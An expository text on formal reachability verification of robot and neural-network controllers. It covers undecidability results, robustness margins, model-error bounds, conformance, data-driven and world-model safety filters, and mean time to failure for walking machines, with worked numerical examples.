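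Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. For example, the proof hadn't ruled out that a bad input might need so many digits that checking it would take too long. They showed that whenever a bad input exists, at least one is short enough to check. The problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. But if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the problem.

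NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. The Reluplex program chooses whether to treat a ReLU unit as active or inactive only when it has to, and reverses the choice if it leads to a contradiction. It proved several properties of networks that had 300 ReLU units each and were intended for use on aircraft.

A controller runs repeatedly, which multiplies the number of units to consider. The navigation network has 128 ReLU units and acts 30 times in six seconds, so an exact analysis would have to track 3,840 on-or-off choices. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

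Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this by building a network that acts as a simple computer. Its state consists of three numbers: the current line of a program and the values of two counters. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. ReLU units can pick out the current line. For example, with p as the line number,

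max(0, p − k + 1) − 2·max(0, p − k) + max(0, p − k − 1)

equals 1 when p = k and 0 for every other whole number. The network computes the next line and counter values, and the "machine" it controls simply feeds these back as the next state. If reaching the program's last line counts as failure, the system fails exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops, so none can decide for every such network whether the system fails.

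An algorithm can still confirm failures in this setting by checking every starting state for a failure after one step, then after two, and so on. Schilling and Zimmermann show that this works for any system whose motion is linear in each of a finite number of modes. The search eventually finds a failure if there is one, but it never ends if the system is safe. No second algorithm can confirm safety whenever the system is safe, because running the two together would decide every case, and the problem is undecidable.

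The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every controller. It doesn't show that any particular robot is impossible to verify, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, counters that can grow forever and an unlimited number of steps. A physical robot has bounded joint angles and a computer with limited precision.

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a leg that swings and then hits the ground. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) note in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* that an algorithm can decide what a hybrid system can reach only if the system belongs to one of the most restricted classes. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) point out in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* that the problem is undecidable for some simple hybrid systems even when both the time and the number of sudden changes are limited.

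With nonlinear motion, even confirming a failure may be impossible. Platzer and Clarke (2007) showed that no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every true statement about where a single stretch of continuous motion leads. This is because a calculation with limited precision may never distinguish a run that just touches the edge of the failure set from one that just misses it, although it can confirm that a run goes well into the set.

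### Safety with a margin

Many of these obstacles disappear if we ignore borderline cases. *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) describes a method for checking certain hybrid systems, and the method can fail only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes procedures that always finish if small changes to the system would not alter the answer, but may otherwise run forever. He argues that the cases where they finish are the ones that matter, because engineers usually design systems to withstand small changes.

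Gao and colleagues make the margin explicit. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and for a limited time and number of sudden changes their algorithm always gives one of two answers:

- safe, which is exact
- δ-unsafe, which means that changing the numbers in the system's description by at most δ could lead to a failure.

Suppose a robot leans at most 1.95 and falls beyond 2. If changes of size δ could raise the lean to 2.05, the algorithm can correctly answer either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". If a smaller δ could raise it only to 1.96, the algorithm must answer "safe". A designer who gets "δ-unsafe" can try a smaller δ or treat the thin margin as a defect. Treating it as a defect is often the better choice for a machine that works near people.

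The benefit depends on how one defines a margin. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes work by Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin showing that major problems for hybrid systems stay undecidable under another definition of robustness.

Some definitions also exclude the proofs that a safe set needs. To show that a set is invariant, a designer has to consider every starting state in it, including those on its edge, where there is no margin. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, solve this for motion that follows polynomial equations over a limited time by allowing a start on the edge as long as the system is strictly inside the set at every later moment.

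In the example, a cart must stay between −2 and 2, and its controller acts at least every half second. At positions of 1 or more, the controller drives the cart left at speed 1. At −1 or less, it drives the cart right at speed 1, and in between it may choose any speed up to 1 in either direction. From 2 the cart immediately moves inwards, and from just below 1 it can reach at most 1.5 before the controller acts again. The cart is therefore still between −2 and 2 after each half second, and repeating the argument proves that it is safe for all time.

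Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that if a hybrid system can reach some state, and still could after any sufficiently small change, a computer can find a proof of this, however long the system takes to get there. A failure with this margin can therefore always be confirmed in principle. Platzer and Qian's method can always confirm safety with a margin over a limited time, but for an unlimited time the designer first has to find a suitable invariant set.

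These theorems guarantee an answer eventually, which may not be soon. Cheng and Kumar, in *Sampling-based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems*, show how the cost depends on the margin. They search for runs that come within ε of failure, using sampled starts and inputs. If the samples are close enough together and the search finds no such run, the original system is safe. With no disturbance, the spacing α between samples has to satisfy

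α < (ε/L_b)·(e^(Lh) − 1)/(e^(L(K+1)h) − 1)

where L limits how fast nearby runs separate, L_b limits how fast the safety margin changes between runs, h is the length of a time step and K is the number of steps.

With L = L_b = 1, steps of 0.1 seconds, a margin of 0.1 and a range of 1 for each variable, a one-second horizon requires about 190 intervals per variable, and a five-second horizon about 15,500. Doubling the margin halves both numbers. With 12 variables, that reduces the number of cells by a factor of 4,096, but even the one-second search would still need more than 10²³ cells.

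## What a reachability proof is worth when the model is wrong

A safety proof applies to the system in the equations and may not hold for a real machine that differs slightly from them. The one-variable robot follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), with pushes w of at most W = 0.1, and the interval from −2 to 2 is safe if 2a + W is at most 2. In the designer's model a is 0.9, so the sum is 1.9 and the interval is safe. If the real controller corrects slightly less than the designer thinks and a is 0.96, the sum is 2.02, and a robot that leans by 2 can fall at the next push.

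### Treating model error as disturbance

The standard repair is to keep the model and allow for a larger disturbance. If e is the unknown error in a, the real motion is

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + [e·x(t) + w(t)]

The designer treats everything in the bracket as one disturbance. Inside the interval the lean is at most 2, so the bracket is at most 2|e| + 0.1. The model's term takes up 1.8 of the permitted 2, leaving 0.2 for the bracket.

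| Largest error allowed for in a | Total disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | safe |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | safe |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | safe, with nothing to spare |
| 0.06 | 0.22 | no provable safe set |

No smaller interval works in the last row either. An interval from −r to r would need 0.96r + 0.1 ≤ r, so r must be at least 2.5, and the robot falls before reaching that value. With a = 0.96, forty consecutive pushes of the largest size in the same direction topple the robot even if it starts upright.

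This robot's safe set disappears all at once because its lean shrinks by itself between pushes. When the lean grows by itself, the set shrinks gradually as the disturbance increases. The robot used earlier to illustrate the search for a safe set is an example. Leans above 0.4 follow x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) − 0.6, and smaller ones go straight to zero. With a total disturbance of up to D, the edge r of the safe set is the lean that the worst push just holds in place:

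1.5r − 0.6 + D = r, so r = 1.2 − 2D

| Total disturbance D | Largest safe set |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| 0.1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| above 0.4 | none |

A designer who assumes D = 0.4 as a precaution gives up two thirds of the set that an exact model without pushes would allow. Assuming too small a D is worse. If the designer assumes 0.1 and the real figure is 0.2, a lean of 0.9 counts as safe under the proof. Pushes of 0.2 in the same direction then increase the lean to 0.95, 1.03, 1.14, 1.31, 1.56 and 1.94, and the robot falls on the seventh step.

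### Whether an inaccurate model can certify anything

Weng and colleagues think no model solves this problem, because an accurate model would make verification unnecessary and an inaccurate one can't provide it. They call this a chicken-or-the-egg dilemma and conclude that certification should rest on tests of the robot itself.

The first half of the argument leaves out verification. Designers usually train learned controllers by trial and reward in a simulator. Even if the simulator were perfect, this training would not prove the controller safe, so someone would still have to verify the finished network.

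A model is accurate enough for a safety proof if its set of possible next states includes the real one, even if it can't predict that state closely. For the first robot above, a model might specify only that a lean between −2 and 2 leads to some lean between −1.98 and 1.98. This model is useless for prediction, but if it is true, the interval from −2 to 2 is safe.

Control engineers call this property reachset conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines it for a model and a target system with the same kinds of inputs and outputs. The model conforms if, at every time step in every test case, the set of outputs it can reach contains the set the target system can reach. If the model can't reach an output, then neither can the system. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024),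 this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the system.

For some requirements, it is not enough to check the reachable set at each step separately. Lützow and colleagues give the example of a pendulum at rest that receives one jolt, either +a or −a, after which its measured angle stays at that value. The reachable set is {+a, −a} at both the first and second steps. These sets also allow the pendulum to be at +a and then at −a, which never happens. A proof that the angle never exceeds some limit is still valid. But for a requirement about the order of events within one run, such as a gear that must stay engaged for 2.5 seconds, the designer needs trace conformance, which means that the model can reproduce every complete output sequence of the real system.

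So the dilemma fails logically, because an inaccurate model can certify a robot as long as the model contains the robot's behaviour. It is harder to settle whether anyone can know that it does.

### Showing that a model contains the robot

To build a conformant model, Lützow and colleagues start from an ordinary model, derived from physics or fitted to data. They keep its equations and add unknown deviations to them, to the starting state and to the inputs. They then use a linear program to find the smallest ranges for these deviations that account for every measured run. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same idea and likewise claims conformance only for the test cases in the data.

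By definition, however, conformance must hold for every possible test case. A single measured output outside the model's reachable set refutes it, but no finite number of outputs inside the set can prove it. The same difficulty applies to proving that a set is safe. Lützow and colleagues therefore give only a limit on the probability that a new run falls outside their model.

If 342 fresh random runs all stay inside the model's reachable sets, the designer can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 2% of runs would leave them. If the designer has also proved that no run inside the sets fails, the same confidence applies to the claim that at most 2% of runs would fail. But seeing no failures in 342 such runs would have supported the same conclusion without a model or a proof.

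The model is still useful because the designer can measure its error in every run, including runs that stay far from a fall. For the first robot, a = 0.96 and the pushes are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. About 300 one-step runs from a lean of 1 are enough to estimate a to within 0.01, and the robot never leans beyond 1.06 in any of them. Those runs would expose the error in the designer's value of 0.9, while a tester who only counted falls would have recorded 300 successes. The estimate helps at a lean of 2 only if the robot follows the same rule there, and runs from a lean of 1 can't show whether it does.

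The measurements must also come from the real machine. The humanoid Atlas R1's speed error was larger on hardware than in simulation, so an error bound taken from the simulator would have been about a third too low.

### A quadrotor that checks its own proof

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) estimate the model's error from flight data and keep checking the estimate during flight.

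Their model of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has two variables, altitude and vertical speed. The difference between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction is the model error d, which may vary from state to state. A Gaussian process, fitted to the measured errors, gives an expected error and a standard deviation σ at every state. The bound used in the proof is

expected error ± 1.96·σ

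which should contain the true error at any one state with probability 95%. A program then computes the value function and the safe set, with the disturbance free to take the worst value within the bound at each state. A learning controller flies the quadrotor inside the safe set, and a safety controller takes over at the edge.

A 95% probability that the bound holds at each state doesn't guarantee 95% for the whole proof. If the errors at 25 states along the edge were independent, the bound would hold at all of them with probability 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The actual probability is higher because errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, but it is hard to calculate. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once.

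They also prove that the bound doesn't have to hold everywhere, because a continuously moving system can leave a set only by crossing its edge. If the bound holds at every state where the value function V equals some α ≥ 0, then a system that starts in the region where V is at least α stays in that region under the safety controller. A model can therefore be badly wrong near the ground and still support a guarantee for a quadrotor that stays above the affected region.

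That requires the quadrotor to detect the error in time. During flight, a program uses the latest measurements to recalculate the probability that the true error at the current state lies within the bound. If this probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even deep inside the safe set. This check limits the chance that the computed safety value is falling at that moment, but it does not guarantee anything about what happens later.

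In one flight, the learning controller began with all its parameters at zero and let the quadrotor drop. The safety controller, which relied on a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped the fall. After about a minute the quadrotor was roughly following its planned path, and it never crashed.

Another flight produced a false proof. After 10 seconds of data, the program replaced the cautious fixed bound with a fitted one that was too narrow, so the safe set was too large. Soon the measured errors kept approaching the new bound's limits, and the online check repeatedly handed control to the safety controller. This kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a third bound, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set of intermediate size.

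For the last experiment, Fisac and colleagues placed a fan on the floor and switched it on after about 45 seconds. The quadrotor had to work harder to stay level in the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion beyond the model's bound of ±2 m/s². It hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with the check it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of that region for the rest of the flight.

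This is good evidence that a machine can stay safe even when its safety proof is false, although a comparison of two flights can't establish a failure rate. The fan was also a fairly easy test, because its effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended. That gave the program time to react and fit the theory's assumption that the error changes gradually from state to state. A walking robot that steps onto ice faces a sudden change, with no such time to react.

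### A quadruped close to the limits of its bound

A bound on model error can also cover a whole controller that the model leaves out. Borquez and colleagues planned a path for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, over a course with poles to weave through, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. Their model had only four continuous variables: two for position, one for heading and one for forward speed. It omitted the separate controller that moved the legs and instead allowed the robot's velocity to deviate from the plan by up to 0.5 m/s in any direction. That allowance had to cover slips, pushes and every way the legs failed to carry out the plan.

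The same seven-hour computation could therefore be used with two very different leg controllers, one based on a physical model and one trained by reinforcement learning, without anyone having to analyse the neural network. But the 0.5 m/s came from an empirical estimate, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. It also covers only collisions with obstacles, because the model doesn't include balance and so can't represent a fall.

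In simulation, Borquez and colleagues disturbed the robot's velocity and ran 100 trials at each disturbance level. The table shows the share of goal-reaching runs that had no collisions. The other planners plan at most a few seconds ahead and choose the best-scoring motion.

| Added disturbance | Planner with reachability | Predictive control | Predictive control with a safety constraint | Random sampling of motions |
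|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.2 m/s | 99% | 84% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.4 m/s | 81% | 48% | 44% | 15% |

At 0.4 m/s, the added disturbance leaves only 0.1 m/s of the 0.5 m/s bound for everything else. Borquez and colleagues explain that the disturbance and the mismatch between plan and legs can together exceed the bound, at which point the guarantee no longer applies. In the collisions, the robot's deepest overlap with an obstacle averaged only 4.8 cm. The grid points were 10 cm apart, so grid error, rather than a broken bound, may have caused some of these collisions. The single collision at 0.2 m/s is less likely to have come from a broken bound, because 0.3 m/s remained for other errors.

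The planner hit obstacles much less often than the alternatives, even though its assumption was broken. A proof with a false premise guarantees nothing, but the controller that comes with it was designed to resist the worst disturbance within a bound that was nearly right, and it still works when the disturbance slightly exceeds that bound.

The real robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials with each leg controller, although people pushed or held it and the ground was loose. Ten successes are weak evidence by themselves, because a robot that collided in 19% of runs, like the simulated one at 0.4 m/s, would complete ten in a row 12% of the time. People pushed the robot by hand and at arbitrary moments, so the trials also don't show how close the disturbances came to 0.5 m/s.

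A robot's falls are harder to prevent with a simple model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let a real four-legged robot learn new gaits, with a recovery controller that took over when the robot was close to falling. They used an approximate model, which treats the robot as a single rigid body, to determine when it was safe to give control back. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes, on tasks that included balancing on two legs, and in simulation the method reduced falls by an average of 48.6% compared with earlier methods. Yang and colleagues assume that the model's error is bounded. Their theorem limits how much this error can worsen the robot's performance on its task, but not how many times the robot falls, and it applies only to linear motion.

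### Reachable sets from data

Several methods compute reachable sets from recorded runs, without a model. They need another assumption in place of the model, as the first robot shows. Suppose the designer doesn't know a, but knows that the next lean is a·x + w, with pushes of at most 0.1. One run from a lean of 2 lands at 1.77. The push was between −0.1 and 0.1, so a lies between 0.835 and 0.935. Then 2a + W is at most 1.97, so this one run proves the interval safe.

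If the pushes can reach 0.3, the proof no longer guarantees safety. A robot with a = 0.96 and a push of −0.15 also lands at 1.77, so the recorded run can't rule it out. From the same start, a push of +0.3 would have taken that robot to 2.22.

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, assume that the system's velocity under any given control has a known Lipschitz constant L. Their data consist of states x_i, the control applied there and the velocity v_i that resulted. At a new state x, the same control must produce a velocity within L·|x − x_i| of v_i. The reachability equation needs the fastest rate at which some control can raise the value function, whose slope is p. Without a model, a program can still calculate a rate that is certainly achievable:

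largest over all data points i of [ p·v_i − L·|x − x_i|·|p| ]

For each data point, the method finds the worst velocity consistent with that point, then uses the most favourable of these worst cases. The true rate is at least this large, so the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

In a simulation of the XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward after take-off, Choi and colleagues began with a small set they already knew was safe. They flew short experiments inside it, enlarged the set with the new data and repeated this 20 times. After 430 simulated flights of one second each, the set contained 51.6% of the volume of the true safe set, and no flight had broken the safety limits. Without a model, this amount of data was not enough to find the rest. The simulation had three variables, and each round took about 40 minutes because the method still solves the equation on a grid.

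The proof holds only if L, the limit on how fast the speed can change with lean, is not set too low. If a lean of 1 moves back towards upright at a speed of 0.5 and L is 1, then a lean of 1.3 must also move back, at a speed of at least 0.2. If the true value of L is 2, a lean of 1.3 might be moving outwards at 0.1, and the method would classify a dangerous state as safe. Choi and colleagues estimated the constants for the XV-15 from flight data and note that tight values may be hard to obtain in advance. No valid L exists for a robot whose velocity jumps when a foot lands.

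*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a robot controlled by a large language model. The language model proposes a short series of actions. A program then uses recorded runs to compute regions that contain every position the robot could reach by carrying out those actions, and checks whether the regions overlap any obstacles. If they do, the program adjusts the actions. If that fails, the robot falls back on an earlier safe plan that ends with braking to a stop. The method doesn't require a theory of how the language model behaves, because it checks each plan before the robot moves.

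The method does need three facts about the robot: a set that contains all the noise, a Lipschitz constant L, and a distance δ such that every possible state and action lies within δ of some recorded data point. Hafez and colleagues estimate L from the data and assume that the values from data collection still hold in operation. A robot that moves from a dry floor to a wet one can violate this assumption even if its program stays the same. The algorithm as printed also enlarges the enclosure by only L·δ/2 on each side, although behaviour can change by L·δ over a distance of δ. L·δ/2 is enough only if δ is instead the spacing between neighbouring data points, so that the nearest one is never more than δ/2 away.

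Noise often has no firm limit, so no finite bound on it holds for every run. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to cover most runs rather than all of them. They fit a simple linear model to some of the runs and use it to predict others from their starting states and inputs. They score each of these other runs by its largest prediction error, after scaling the error at each step by how much errors usually vary there. The second largest of 100 scores sets the allowance for error around the model's reachable sets. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of new runs then stay inside the enlarged sets from start to finish. This guarantee needs at least 59 scored runs, which is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 rounded up.

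Huang and colleagues compared their sets with those of an older method that covers every noise sequence within a known bound. After five steps on a linear system with five variables, the older method's sets were 2.6 times as large as theirs for one type of noise and 47 million times as large for another.

The method replaces a noise bound with the assumption that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A designer who records runs with one controller and then verifies another breaks that assumption. To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues collected data with random inputs, then tested the sets on runs that started at a corner of the starting region and always applied an extreme input. They compared their method with two others that calibrate the sets directly on the recorded states rather than on prediction errors.

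| Share of runs inside the sets | Calibrated on prediction errors | Calibrated on states, with a model | Calibrated on states, without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the data | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| New starts and new controller | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

All three methods carry the same 95% guarantee under the original conditions. The first kept its coverage when those conditions changed because a run's prediction error comes mostly from noise, which stayed the same. A run's position, by contrast, depends directly on where it starts and how the controller steers it. The second advantage of a model over counting failures is that evidence gathered with one controller can support claims about the next, whereas we would have to count safe runs again from zero.

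The coverage under new conditions was only observed. Guaranteeing it would require a limit on the model's own error, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. The test system was also linear and simulated, so a linear model could fit it almost perfectly. A change in the noise itself, such as a new floor surface, would affect all three methods.

### Reachability inside a learned world model

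Some robots observe the world only through cameras and have to avoid failures that no one can write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. For these robots, researchers run the reachability analysis inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes that list.

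In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), one network learns from labelled images which latent states count as failures. Another learns the value function by trying out actions in the world model's predictions, without moving the robot. During operation, a latent safety filter compares the value after each proposed action with a threshold and substitutes a safer action if the value is too low. The latent state has 544 numbers, too many to compute the value function exactly, so the learned value function is itself an approximation.

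The filter inherits every mistake in the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the world model, outside its training data, predicted that a robot on its way to a failure would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A value function trained on such predictions overestimates safety, so the filter can miss even kinds of failure that were in the training data.

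One remedy is to train several prediction networks and treat a state as unsafe when they disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a simple case in which this doesn't work. A simulated car that can only steer has to avoid obstacles, and its world model learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the same wrong speed, so they agreed throughout the zone, and the car collided. The car also collided when it used a second existing filter, which compares the value function with a target computed from the same world model. The objection of Weng and colleagues applies in full here, because both filters checked an inaccurate model against itself or against others with the same error.

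At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent distances to set a radius q, then judges the next action by the lowest value anywhere within q of the predicted state. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal report that the method also significantly reduced failures in other tests, including those on a simulated robot arm and real hardware.

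Their guarantee limits the share of time steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it does not cover collisions. With target rates of 10% for the adjustment during the run and 5% for the earlier calibration, a step size of 0.1 and a run of 100 steps, the limit is 25% of the steps. Those steps could include the few in which the car first enters the zone, when the error has just jumped and the radius has not yet grown to match it. The filter also caps the radius at a value taken from calibration runs, and the guarantee assumes that the new run resembles them. A slippery patch that was absent from the calibration runs violates that assumption.

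A world model can predict every latent state correctly and still be unsafe to rely on, because the latent state may leave out information that safety depends on. If the camera can't show whether an opaque cup is full, a full cup and an empty one have the same latent state, but tilting is dangerous only for the full one. The filter has to treat the two alike, so it either forbids tilting the empty cup or allows tilting the full one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes using recorded transitions with safety labels to measure how much unnecessary caution a given latent state forces on a filter. It also points out that a certificate for the latent state doesn't automatically certify the true system. For it to do so, the designer would have to show that the world model contains the robot's real behaviour, including whatever the camera can't see.

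## Whether an absolutely safe set exists

In their 2022 paper on legged robots, Weng and colleagues write that "the absolute safe set may not even exist" because the range of states is large and high-dimensional and the disturbances are random. The disturbances can prevent a safe set from existing, but the size of the range only makes one hard to find.

The remark could mean any of three things:

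- No starting state is safe for ever.
- No starting state is safe even for the length of a test, such as 10 seconds.
- Some set is safe for ever, but no test can identify it.

Under Weng and colleagues' definition, the first two are equivalent, because every run has to end in a state that is also a safe starting state. They differ for the looser claim that a robot won't fall within 10 seconds, which doesn't restrict where the run ends.

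### When disturbances have a limit

The one-variable robot follows x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is a push of size at most W, and fails when its lean x exceeds 2 in either direction. If pushes of size W keep coming from the same side, the lean approaches W/(1 − 0.9), or 10W. When W is at most 0.2, the interval from −2 to 2 is safe. When W is larger, enough of these pushes will topple the robot from any start, so no safe set exists.

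Control theorists have studied such questions for decades, and *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys the earlier work. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* gives an exact condition for linear systems that settle exponentially when undisturbed. If the disturbances are bounded and the permitted region includes its boundary, a safe set exists exactly when the smallest closed invariant set fits inside the region. In the example, this set runs from −10W to 10W.

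Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016), in *How scaling of the disturbance set affects robust positively invariant sets*, multiply all the permitted disturbances by a common factor and prove that a safe set exists up to one critical value of this factor but not above it. If the robot's nominal limit is 0.1, the critical factor is 2. Their theorem covers stable linear systems with a bounded, convex permitted region around the resting state, and their algorithm calculates the critical factor to any desired precision. For such a model, the designer can determine whether a safe set exists under an assumed disturbance limit, but someone still has to estimate the real limit.

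If W is 0.21, just above the critical value, some starting states are still safe for a limited time. The edge of the set that is safe for k steps is 2.1 − 0.1/0.9^k.

| Horizon in steps | Starts that are safe for that long |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.99 to 1.99 |
| 10 | −1.81 to 1.81 |
| 20 | −1.28 to 1.28 |
| 28 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
| 29 | none |

If each step lasts 0.02 seconds, no start is safe for even 0.6 seconds. Yet this robot might hardly ever fall. If the pushes are independent and spread evenly between −0.21 and 0.21, a standard bound on sums of random numbers shows that a robot starting upright has less than a 2% chance of falling in a year of continuous operation. A fall from upright takes at least 29 steps of pushes that are nearly all close to the maximum and in the same direction. The absence of a safe set shows that some sequence of pushes can make the robot fall, but not how likely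 that sequence is.

In this example, the safe sets shrink as the horizon grows and become empty at a finite horizon. In other systems, there can be a safe start for every finite horizon but no start that is safe forever. Suppose a robot uses one unit of battery charge per step and fails when it has no charge left for the next step. If it could start with any finite amount of charge, it could have enough to last any given number of steps, but never enough to last forever.

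In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) asked whether some controller could keep a system in a region forever. He constructed an example in which this was possible for any finite number of steps but not forever, and proved that compactness conditions rule out such cases. A simple system that meets these conditions moves continuously, with additive disturbances, in a region that is bounded and includes its boundary. If no starting state of such a system is safe forever, then there is a finite horizon beyond which no starting state is safe. A battery with a fixed capacity behaves this way. The guarantee need not apply to a walking robot, because its state can jump when a foot lands.

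*The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) makes the same distinction for systems whose motion follows polynomial equations. The k-th set in a shrinking sequence consists of the starting states that are safe for k steps, and the limit consists of those that are safe forever. A designer who stops the calculation early may therefore have a non-empty set even though the limit is empty.

The third reading, in which a safe set exists but no test can identify it, also applies to the one-variable robot. At W = 0.2 every start from −2 to 2 is safe forever, and at W = 0.2001 none is. With W = 0.2001, a robot that starts at a lean of 2 falls at the next step only if the push exceeds 0.2, which happens about once in 4,000 attempts if the pushes are spread evenly. No start is more dangerous, so a tester who draws starts at random could run thousands of tests without noticing any difference between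 the two robots.

### When disturbances have no limit

Engineers often model disturbances with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which gives pushes of any size a nonzero probability. An upright one-variable robot falls in one step if a push exceeds 2. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of this is about 3 in 100 billion.

This makes an eventual fall certain. The chance of falling at the next step is smallest when the robot is upright, so in every state it is at least some fixed positive number p. The chance of surviving n steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Because p is positive, no set is absolutely safe over any number of steps, even one.

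This conclusion is the same for all Gaussian pushes, but the time until the fall varies enormously. If the standard deviation of the pushes is σ, the lean settles into a bell curve with standard deviation

σ/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.29σ

For σ = 0.1, this standard deviation is 0.23, so the failure limit of 2 is 8.7 standard deviations away. For σ = 0.3, it is 0.69, and the limit is only 2.9 standard deviations away.

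To estimate the mean time to failure, suppose the robot could continue after exceeding the limit. With σ = 0.3, it would be beyond the limit in about one step in 270. These steps come in clusters because a large lean takes several steps to decay, so the average wait for the first one is longer, about 640 steps. With σ = 0.1, the average wait is about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ steps.

| Standard deviation of the pushes | Distance to the failure limit | Mean time to failure at 0.02 seconds per step |
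|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 standard deviations | about 230 million years |
| 0.3 | 2.9 standard deviations | about 13 seconds |

A designer who insisted on an absolutely safe set would reject both robots, because the proof of safety requires every push to be at most 0.2 and both receive larger ones. The first robot receives a larger push about twice a second, but these pushes come from both sides and the lean dies away between them. The second receives one about 25 times a second and soon falls.

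Mean times like these are very sensitive to the estimated noise. If σ is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the mean time to failure is roughly 800 times shorter. The figure of 230 million years is also not a realistic forecast, because it depends entirely on the probability of extremely large pushes, which nobody has measured. If someone knocks the robot over once a year on average, its mean time to failure is at most a year, whatever its ordinary noise.

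### Mean time to failure for walking machines

A metastable system stays near its usual behaviour for a long time but eventually leaves it. Byl and Tedrake (2009) apply this idea to walking on uneven ground in *Metastable Walking Machines*. They note that a walker on many kinds of random terrain, including Gaussian terrain, is certain to fall eventually, so they propose measuring its stability by the average number of steps before a fall.

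Their method starts by dividing the walker's possible states just after a footfall, or at another fixed point in the stride, into a finite list. One extra state represents all falls, and the walker never leaves it. They use a model to calculate the probability of going from each state to every other in one step, and write these probabilities in a table T. The mean number of steps before a fall from state i is then

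m_i = 1 + Σ T_ij · m_j, summed over the states in which the walker has not fallen

This counts the next step plus the average number still to come after it.

For example, suppose a walker is either steady or wobbling. When steady, it stays steady with probability 0.99 and starts to wobble with probability 0.01. When wobbling, it recovers with probability 0.8, keeps wobbling with probability 0.1 and falls with probability 0.1. The equations are

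m_steady = 1 + 0.99·m_steady + 0.01·m_wobbling

m_wobbling = 1 + 0.8·m_steady + 0.1·m_wobbling

Their solution is 910 steps from the steady state and 810 from the wobbling one.

Byl and Tedrake also give a shortcut for estimating the mean time to failure. Once a walker has survived for a while, its starting state usually has little effect on what happens next, and its chance of surviving each step is nearly constant. This chance is λ₂, the second largest eigenvalue of T, so the mean time to failure is about 1/(1 − λ₂) steps. In the example, λ₂ is 0.9989, which gives 909 steps.

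They first applied the method to a rimless wheel, a central weight with eight spokes, which rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. The wheel fails when it is too slow to get over the next spoke. The ground slopes down by 8° on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5° from step to step. They divided the wheel's speed into 250 values and found that λ₂ = 0.999998446, which corresponds to an average of about 643,600 steps before failure. With a nearly constant risk per step, about 1.5% of wheels would stop within 10,000 steps, and 63% would stop before reaching the average.

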